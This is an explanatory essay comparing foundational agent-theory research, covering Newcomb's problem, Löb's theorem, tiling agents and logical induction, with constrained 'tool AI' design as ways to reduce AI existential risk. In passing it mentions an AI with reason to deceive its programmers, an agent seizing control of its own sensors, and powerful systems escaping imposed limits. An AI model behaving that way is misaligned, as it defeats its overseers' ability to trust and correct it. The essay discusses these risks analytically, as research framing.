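# Foundational theory or constrained design: which AI safety research most reduces existential risk

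## The choice between research programmes and how to compare them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will cause such a catastrophe. They picture a system that plans and acts far better than people do, has goals nobody intended, and has become too powerful for anyone to correct or switch off. AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a person or institution wants. AI safety is a broader term that covers accidents of every size, including the crash of a single self-driving car.

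People who want to lower existential risk from AI disagree about which research to do, and much of the disagreement is over whether to pursue foundational theory or constrained design. Foundational theory is the search for general, often mathematical, accounts of how an intelligent agent should reason and decide. The part concerned with agents, called agent foundations, covers decision theory, uncertainty about mathematical facts, reasoning about oneself, and trust in successors. One example is functional decision theory, a rule for making choices that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017.

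Constrained and controlled design means building AI systems that are safe because people limit and supervise their abilities, goals, scope or freedom to act. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* gives Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky used the term "tool" AI for a system that reports answers or plans without carrying them out.

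### Decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given an agent's beliefs and goals. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

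| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000 × *q* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The choice cannot change *q*, so a CDT agent takes both. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a CDT agent's expected payoff as 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who reliably takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

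Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of rules, including functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. An LDT agent treats its choice and the prediction of that choice in the same way. It reasons that the other party has very probably filled the opaque box if the agent takes only that box, and has very probably left it empty if the agent takes both. It therefore takes one box.

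Evidential decision theory, an older rival, also recommends taking one box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains the money. But it gives the wrong answer in a case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent gives up smoking to avoid evidence that it has the lesion, even though quitting does not lower its risk of cancer. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's decision.

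Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays according to the act she expects, however the agent arrives at it, so any agent can collect the million by being predictably willing to take one box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and sides with CDT. The theories can disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because with these payoffs taking one box has the higher average payoff once her accuracy passes 50.05%. Neal describes realistic set-ups in which a predictor exploits ordinary statistical patterns, and argues that a participant there should take both boxes. Near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. A participant who might be the simulation has a causal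 reason to take one box, so on Neal's analysis CDT then recommends one-boxing too. Simulating a person's thoughts is beyond present technology, but anyone who has a program's code can run a second copy of it, which is one reason the puzzle interests people who think about AI.

### How the dispute arose

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute, a charity that argued for working out the theory of a safe, or "Friendly", AI before anyone built a machine much more intelligent than people. Its best-documented early critic was Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. On the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky agreed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

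Part of the difficulty was timing. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from expected norms. Tallinn conceded that the exact value of such tools was hard to assess because nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly the issue.

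In the critique of May 2012, Karnofsky went further and imagined that the Institute had built a very powerful AI, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had asked a hundred of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. Even then Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because the plan depended entirely on a complex theory that no experiment had tested. The goals, the proof or the machine's picture of the world might be wrong. Yudkowsky and the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, both posted replies, and the Institute did not change direction. By October 2013 it had been renamed MIRI, and in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that the next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

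These exchanges produced four positions. MIRI's researchers, who later named their agenda highly reliable agent design (HRAD), held that a theory of reasoning and decision must come first, because people cannot make a powerful agent safe without understanding agency. Advocates of constrained design want to build systems with deliberate limits and learn from testing them. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in the debate, argued that some foundational work, especially decision theory, could raise the risk by helping people build unsafe AI sooner. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports that Dai gave this as a reason to stop such research. Others want organisations to gather evidence before putting most of their effort behind one approach.

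### A simple way to compare programmes

A programme lowers existential risk only if several things go right in a row. The work has to mature before the dangerous systems arrive. It has to fit the systems that developers actually build. And once people apply it, it has to remove some share of the risk. Against this stands any risk that the research itself creates, for instance by speeding up AI development. For a fixed amount of labour, say a hundred researchers for ten years, the comparison is:

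*net share of risk removed = (chance of maturing in time) × (chance of fitting, if mature) × (share of risk removed, if both hold) − (risk added)*

The figures below are purely illustrative, and they leave the added risk at zero for the moment.

| Programme | Matures in time | Fits the systems built | Share of risk removed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational theory | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
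| Constrained design | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.2% |
| Foundational theory, with better fit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0% |

The percentages are shares of the existing risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, removing 4.2% of it would bring the chance down to 9.58%. In the first set of figures, theory would remove more of the risk if it succeeded, but design comes out ahead because it is more likely to arrive and to be usable. Doubling theory's chance of fit reverses the order. The two are equal when that chance is 0.42, and few people could say with confidence whether the true value is higher or lower. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, also focused on fit in an influential 2017 critique of HRAD.

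The comparison is just as sensitive to the subtracted term. Theory with the better fit leads design by 0.8 percentage points, so if theoretical work added even 1% to the existing risk, design would be ahead again. Dai's worry therefore does not depend on decision theory being very dangerous, because a small harm is enough to change the ranking when the expected benefit is only a few per cent.

The other positions also affect particular terms. Someone who thinks that a powerful AI will escape its limits, or that competing firms will remove them, should use a number below 0.1 for design. Someone who expects AI systems to do much of the theoretical work will raise the 0.2. People who would rather wait hope for better estimates of every term, but waiting means that research starts later and has less time to mature.

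The formula omits the value of half-finished theory, although Rice and Manheim describe a modest case for HRAD that rests on such partial gains in understanding. It also treats the programmes as separate, whereas engineers might learn from a good theory which limits to impose, and theorists might learn from early systems which problems are real. The factors can also change together. If advanced AI takes longer to arrive, theory has more time to mature, but the kinds of system that people build have more time to change.

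### Marginal value and neglectedness

The total value of a research field is the amount of risk that all the work ever put into it would remove. Its marginal value is the amount that one more researcher or dollar would remove. A student choosing a career needs the marginal figure, which can differ greatly from the total because early researchers usually take the most accessible problems. Suppose that every doubling of a field's workforce brings the same gain. One more researcher then adds about ten times as much to a field of 10 people as to a field of 100. A less important field can therefore be the better choice if it is sufficiently neglected, meaning that it receives little work relative to what it could use.

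Agent foundations is a small field. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that 620 full-time equivalents were working at active technical AI safety organisations in September 2025. The three active agent foundations groups account for 8 of these, while groups labelled interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, have about 120. The dataset also lists MIRI twice, once as a technical group with 10 full-time equivalents, marked as closed in 2024, and once as an advocacy group.

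This count is not enough to conclude that the next researcher should go into theory. The groups labelled AI control, which is squarely constrained design, total only 11, so by these labels both sides of the dispute can claim to be neglected. The labels are also crude, because each organisation gets only one, which hides control work or theory inside larger groups. A commenter pointed out that the count also misses academics who do safety research outside safety organisations. A field may also be small because informed people tried it and left, and neglect makes another researcher more valuable only if the field is promising. Finally, a theory that is useful only when complete may need a minimum number of people, in which case a lone newcomer adds less than the rule of doublings implies.

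Experts who rank priorities seem to distinguish importance from value for money. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than twenty specialists named the ten most important priorities in AI security and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. The cost-effective list leaned towards shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most important items tended to need government-scale action or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out. In an earlier *Expert Survey*, 53 people rated 105 technical areas for importance and tractability. They favoured tests for dangerous capabilities, the study of how abilities emerge with scale, and oversight of AI agents. Tractability is close to marginal value, but neither rating separately measures the harm that research might do.

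### Critch's ranking of 2020

An earlier attempt did take harm into account. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) gave each of ten existing research areas a score out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety, meaning the prevention of AI risks as grave as human extinction. Critch also scored how much a researcher would learn from each area and how neglected it was, measured by how far its technical progress fell short of the need. Critch called all the scores "entirely subjective". They grew out of a report that Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), wrote with David Krueger. CHAI (2020) described the report as relating twenty-nine research directions to existential risk.

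| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
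| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Critch's ranking reflects his theory of how technical work helps. He expected governments and the public to make demands on AI companies, and thought researchers could do the most good by showing in advance that companies could meet them. A company finds it harder to call a rule unreasonable when a method for complying with it already exists. Fairness and accountability therefore rank higher, even though they have little direct connection with extinction.

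Out-of-distribution robustness research studies how to keep an AI reliable in conditions unlike its training. Critch rated it 1/10 because he thought companies already had strong reasons to fund it and would use the results mostly to release products sooner. He also thought the field paid little attention to society.

Critch's 3/10 for agent foundations has a different explanation. Critch considered the area fundamental. If AI systems perform some risky operation a million times, such as taking over a task from a person or upgrading another AI, then even 55% confidence that no catastrophe follows requires each operation to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%. Reaching that figure requires understanding agents very well. But the same understanding could help someone manipulate public opinion or build a powerful decision-making system hostile to human existence. Critch therefore favoured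 applying the theory to interpretability, fairness and social choice, and doubted the worth of applying it to AI capabilities in general. The 3/10 reflects a large benefit minus a large possible harm, and agent foundations also has the highest educational score in the table. Side-effect minimisation, the area in the list closest to constrained design, scored 4/10 on the measure that gave agent foundations 3/10.

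Commenters contested the low scores, and the sharpest exchange was about robustness. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If so, better robustness research would lead companies to release systems sooner, but the systems would be no safer. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability alongside other qualities, such as speed, in which case the research would make the world's AI more reliable. Critch agreed that he was making the assumption Christiano described and defended it, arguing that reliability dominates real deployment decisions. Neither cited evidence of how companies decide, and the 1/10 score depends heavily on how they do.

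Critch had extended the argument to alignment as a whole, arguing that it too hastens the release of powerful systems. A commenter named Nisan objected that companies would release badly aligned systems anyway, and that better methods would give regulators something to insist on. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used Critch's own theory of governance demands to argue against the scores. He expected most such demands to take the form "make your system have property P", which a developer would meet by training for P and then using robustness research to make sure P held everywhere.

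Before accepting any ranking, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, wanted to know how fast each kind of work would advance by default, how much it depended on the others, and how many resources each additional bit of progress would take. Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual rankings came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks were. Critch's later replies bear this out. Critch assigned the largest share of the probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, such as competition and political instability among many systems that each serve their own user well.

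## The case for foundational theory first

Critch saw a large benefit in agent foundations before subtracting the harm he feared. MIRI's researchers argued for that benefit at greatest length. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) split the problem of making a smarter-than-human AI safe into three: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to make it cooperate when they correct their mistakes, and how to specify good goals. They called work on the first problem HRAD and gave it most of their attention because it offered the most questions researchers could start on immediately.

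They looked for neglected problems that mattered more for safe AI than for AI in general, and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI. For example, an AI with poor vision could still do useful work on computer vision, but an AI with reason to deceive its programmers would be a bad choice for removing that reason.

Soares and Fallenstein argued, in part, that testing is not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search, run on real hardware, for an oscillator (a circuit that produces a repeating signal). The search turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger solutions, so they wanted to know both whether a system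 passed its tests and why it should work.

Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess to illustrate the kind of explanation they wanted for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution in which a program follows every line of play to its end and works backwards to the best move. No computer can do this for the whole game, but programmers can use the ideal to see what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein named four areas where general intelligence lacked such an explanation.

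### The four problems

**Naturalised induction** is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. The standard ideal of induction comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. An agent observes a stream of bits and predicts the next ones. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the stream. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as likely. The agent discards programs whose predictions are wrong.

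This ideal places the agent outside the world it studies. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who lives inside her environment. Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she cannot hold one complete model of it, let alone many. Nobody had a version of Solomonoff's ideal for an agent in her position.

A related difficulty is specifying a goal that still applies when an AI changes its model of the world. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the AI comes to model the world with quantum physics instead, it needs some way to identify the atoms in the new model. Rewarding the AI for what it observes would avoid this problem but create another, because a capable agent could take control of its own sensors.

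**Decision theory** needs an account of what would happen if an agent took an action that it will not take. A deterministic program takes exactly one action in a given situation, so its designers have to define what the consequences of the other actions are. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Say each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a copy that defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. Because the copies always make the same move, they can only score 2 each or 1 each. But an agent that reasons causally treats the other copy's move as fixed, finds that defecting always gains a point, and so defects and scores 1. To do better, the agent has to treat the two moves as logically linked, and nobody has a general method for finding such links. For instance, it is unclear what an agent should conclude about an opponent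 that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches its choices 98% of the time.

**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. But a real reasoner may have the full plans of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes and still be unable to work out which chute. An advanced AI would face this constantly, because predicting the effects of a plan or a piece of software may take more computation than it has available.

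**Vingean reflection**, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. If a parent agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The parent therefore has to judge the successor by general features, such as the way it reasons. This matters if people build a moderately intelligent system that then builds a superintelligent one, because the outcome would depend on the first system's judgement of the second.

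### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Work on the fourth problem produced MIRI's best-known negative result. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* uses "tiling" for an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. In the simplest model, every agent in the chain reasons in the same formal system and trusts its successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

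Call the system T, and suppose it includes basic arithmetic. Write □φ for the claim that T contains a proof of the statement φ. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

So T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ itself. The derivation uses a sentence ψ, built with Gödel's technique for self-reference, that T proves equivalent to "□ψ → φ". It also uses three standard facts about provability: if T proves a statement, it proves that the statement is provable; T proves that its proofs can be chained together; and T proves □ψ → □□ψ.

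1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ.
2. T therefore proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Since T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 3, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
5. T has now proved ψ, so it also proves □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

An agent that acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe might consider building a successor that follows the same rule but can search through more proofs. The natural argument for building it is that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, so whatever it does will be safe. For the last step, T must prove □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe) for every action *b*, meaning that if T proves an action safe, it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. The first agent therefore cannot approve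 the successor on these grounds, even though the two reason identically. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this obstacle is to let the parent reason in a stronger system, T₁, which is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then trust a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can trust only agents that reason in a still weaker system, so the systems get weaker with each generation. Soares and Fallenstein mention partial solutions. They concede that the obstacle might look like a quirk of formal logic, but reply that early attempts to combine logic with probability had already run into many of the same difficulties.

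Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed how programs that read each other's source code could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two programs cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ is provable, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates. T can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T also proves φ, and both programs cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because each cooperates only when it can prove that the other will.

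How much the obstacle matters depends on what the AI is free to change. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's call for help with tiling research, agreed that the problem was important for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter would have preferred research in which one level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI built on it becomes very powerful, since this might make useful properties easier to prove. The theorem is also hardly relevant to developers who choose a new model by training and testing it, because they don't rely on a proof from the old model.

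### Logical induction

MIRI had more success with logical uncertainty. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein found none of the existing proposals for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements fully satisfactory. Two years later Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which uses a betting market to define good beliefs about unproved mathematics.

Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n*, the reasoner's probability for φ, written P<sub>n</sub>(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. If the reasoner gives a conjecture a probability of 50%, its share costs 50 cents. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly publishes theorems.

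A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its trades must vary continuously with the prices. Many of its bets stay unsettled for a long time, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some floor but has no upper limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices.

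Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 40 cents and "not φ" at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the trader makes 10 cents either way. If the reasoner made mistakes of this size on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making such mistakes.

The same criterion covers questions that only look random. Suppose a series of digits of π is so far along that nobody can calculate them by the day they come up for trade. About one in ten is a 7, and no efficient method can predict which ones better than that rate does. If the reasoner keeps charging 20 cents for "this digit is a 7", a trader can sell the shares, pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, and make an average of 10 cents on each. By staking only a small part of its funds at a time, the trader can limit its losses while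 its possible gains keep growing. To meet the criterion, the reasoner's probabilities must therefore approach 10% in the long run.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and merges them into one trader. Each day it looks for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades vary continuously with the prices.

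A logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it is nearly certain that its future probability for φ will be above 90%, its present probability for φ will, in the limit, be at least about 90%. Using approximate probability instead of proof gives it a form of self-trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for a purely proof-based agent. But the result concerns beliefs about mathematics, and trusting the actions of a more intelligent agent with its own goals would require more than this result.

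The criterion also sets no limit on how long any of this takes. A reasoner would still meet it if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction is good evidence that small groups of theorists can solve some of these problems, but it gives no reason to think the solutions are more likely to fit the systems that developers build.

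### Why start with theory

Open Philanthropy's staff spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down MIRI's reasons in detail. In 2017 Dewey fell back on a shorter version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
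3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to produce an AI with catastrophically wrong goals.
4. Without such an account, then, designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

Nate Soares, who by then was MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but reworded the third step. In his version, many early design mistakes that seem small make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can therefore write past the end of the memory set aside for the copy, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades.

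The comparison shows how a minor convention can become too widespread to remove. It supports the second step less well, because C's designers had the relevant theory. BCPL, an earlier language, stored a string's length first, and they chose the other method partly for convenience. Programmers have also had fifty years to patch the consequences. The AI argument is more alarming because its first step rules out that kind of repair.

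Soares also denied that MIRI expected an AI's code to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" before anyone should run it. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work. The next most likely result was that it would be misaligned in ways obvious enough for developers to know not to release it. If a careful team failed, he thought, it would most probably be by getting stuck, unable either to build advanced AI or to fix a system it knew to be unsafe. This claim is milder than Dewey's third step. It also shifts some of the danger to less careful teams, because a team that knows its system is unsafe can wait without causing a catastrophe, but a less careful one might go ahead in the meantime.

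Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave a more technical version of the worry. Taylor distinguished the reasoning that designers write and understand from the reasoning that emerges inside the parts they train. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, understood the tree search and the training method, but not how the trained network picked promising moves. Taylor supposed that the first AI systems able to decide the world's future would be good at working out which actions achieve a goal. If that skill develops inside a trained part, it will probably come with a goal that nobody chose. HRAD research would help designers put the skill in the part of the system they understand.

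In his reply to Taylor, Soares said he did not think designers needed a theory of good reasoning to build a highly capable AI, and that he would worry less if they did. In that case, nobody could build the dangerous system before someone had worked out the theory. MIRI's case depends on the claim that trial and error is enough to make a system powerful but not enough to make it safe. Developers have since built very capable language models without HRAD's help, which supports the first half of the claim. The main dispute is over the second half, which advocates of constrained design reject.

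### Four arguments for the same research

People who defend HRAD expect different things from it. Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for it and found that proponents sometimes used more than one or were unclear about which they meant.

| Argument | What the research must produce | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental usefulness | Some insight that helps with AI safety | The insight is worth more than any harm the research does |
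| Removing confusion | A clearer grasp of agency, perhaps without a finished theory | Clearer concepts are enough to help, and other programmes will not succeed without them |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI whose reasoning people understand | Such a theory exists, and developers can and do use it |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly what any agent will do | Such a theory exists and covers systems whose inner workings nobody designed |

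The argument from incidental usefulness is the easiest to defend, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer HRAD to anything else. Under the other three arguments, HRAD is the most important kind of AI safety research, and nobody can align a smarter-than-human AI without it. All three therefore fail if a different programme turns out to be good enough.

MIRI's own staff have most often argued for foundational theory on the grounds that it removes confusion, or provides "deconfusion". Demski wrote in 2018 that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while researchers were so confused about intelligence and agency. He did not believe there was a true decision theory waiting to be found. Yudkowsky expected any technique that carried over to a real AI to have a very simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain. Richard Ngo,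 another AI safety researcher, has objected that work on machine learning also removes confusion, so the value of understanding does not by itself favour HRAD.

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of reasoning or engineering on top of it, as physicists can with their best theories. An imprecise theory is more like a useful analogy. Rohin Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise, and he thinks imprecise theories are too far removed from a working AI to help align it.

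The precise specification argument needs only one good design, but somebody has to choose to build it. A theory that could predict any agent would be useful whatever developers built, which makes it the most valuable of the four outcomes and the hardest to achieve. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument for HRAD, although some critics seemed to assume it was the argument. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents outside MIRI, does argue for a theory of this kind. He compares it with statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws of quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate directly from those laws.

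### What decision theory research is for

Decision theory is the part of HRAD whose purpose outsiders most often misunderstand. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, wrote in the 2018 post *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied the subject because its puzzles reveal holes in the current understanding of good reasoning. He denied the natural guess that MIRI wanted to find the correct theory and program it into an AI.

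Bensinger compared decision theory with probability theory. Humans evolved the ability to reason about uncertain things without anyone understanding probability. An engineer could perhaps build a system with that ability by trial and error, but would have trouble predicting which designs would work or finding the root cause of a fault. Similarly, knowing the law of gravity is not enough to build a rocket, but rocket engineers would be foolish to start without it.

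He also quoted a more mathematical explanation from Soares. Let *f* be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The whole problem of AI is then to find an action that makes *f* large. Designers need a theory of logical uncertainty because no machine can calculate *f* exactly. They also need decision theory to choose the right *f*, because "if the AI takes this action" has more than one meaning. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores higher if *f* holds their contents fixed, and taking one scores higher if *f* lets the prediction vary with the action.

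MIRI's earlier agenda was closer to the natural guess than Bensinger's account suggests. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that an ideal decision theory could reveal a procedure "for real agents to approximate", and warned that systems using causal reasoning might behave badly even with good goals. Giving engineers a target overlaps with removing confusion, but a target has to be correct, or nearly so, while research can remove confusion without ever producing a finished theory.

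Wei Dai set out a still more limited view in 2019. Dai thought that decision theory research was useful for:

- learning about the nature of rationality and philosophy, and so helping with problems in ethics and in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how its questions can be answered correctly;
- understanding how an AI might fail because of a flawed way of making decisions;
- making progress on connected puzzles, such as free will, logical uncertainty and coordination between agents;
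- strengthening the foundations of human rationality.

Dai wanted AI systems that could find and repair their own mistakes by doing philosophy well. He compared this with factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is easier than attacking the number directly. He wanted this because he did not expect the research to supply a correct theory to build into a superintelligent AI, or to help show that a particular AI had no decision-theoretic flaws. Nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, any definition might itself contain one, and researchers could never rule out having missed one.

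One commenter asked how people could trust an AI to remove flaws they could not detect themselves. Dai guessed that people already do philosophy well enough for their errors to be correctable, whereas they do not seem to start anywhere near a correct decision theory. Yudkowsky had rejected such plans in 2012. He thought philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and that anyone who knew it could probably find the answer without a superintelligent machine. If he is right, handing the problem to an AI saves very little of the theoretical work.

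Another commenter pointed out that most of Dai's purposes would justify many other kinds of research. Dai agreed, and said the list was not meant to show that decision theory deserved more effort than competing research. Dai still found the subject more tractable than most of philosophy, because a theory has to solve so many puzzles at once that real progress is easier to recognise. But Dai conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years counted against this view.

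### Who works on agent foundations now

MIRI, which started the programme, has turned to other work. In the 2025 newsletter issue *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark described a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Yudkowsky had already come to think too little time remained for agent foundations to have much effect.

The people still doing this research work alone or in very small groups. Kosoy looks for mathematical guarantees about agents that learn. Alex Altair runs a research group called Dovetail. Wentworth and David Lorell study the conditions under which different minds will arrive at the same basic concepts.

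Demski has continued to work on tiling, and researchers have moved away from the formal proofs where the Löbian obstacle first appeared. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* start from a 2025 tiling result that assumes an agent knows exactly which action its later self will judge best. The notes allow this knowledge to be wrong by a small amount, ε, and show that the error carries through to the final result without growing. For an agent to end up with no reason to alter itself, the error must also shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every alteration it might consider.

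In 2023 David Manheim, Rice's co-author, gave an updated defence of the field that no longer relied on the claim that safe AI is impossible without a finished theory. He pointed out that machine learning researchers were investigating problems theorists had identified years earlier, and that current theory might help them in the same way. He also thought that advanced AI might take longer to arrive than many people expected. Even if developers managed to align systems of roughly human ability, or governments kept them in check, he expected those methods to fail with far more capable systems. Practical safety work would then give theorists time, perhaps a decade or two, to prepare for superintelligence.

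Unlike MIRI's original argument, this defence doesn't require the theory to be ready before the first powerful systems. But it does require other people's safety work to prevent disaster until the theory is ready. Manheim accepted that cutting research urgently needed in the next decade would be foolish. But he did not think AI safety was so short of money that funding theory would take much from other work, and he doubted that the mathematicians who might work on theory would be equally useful in machine learning.

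## The case for limited and controlled AI systems first

Advocates of constrained design would start with the practical safety work that Manheim leaves to others. They argue that well-chosen limits can make an AI safe enough to use before anyone has a full theory of how an intelligent agent should reason.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum post, reprints the part of Karnofsky's critique that deals with tool AI. Karnofsky described both a tool and an agent as two-step programs. Both first work out which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows people the action, its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instructions for acting, and Karnofsky thought this was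 possible with almost all existing software. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its best answers with a score for each.

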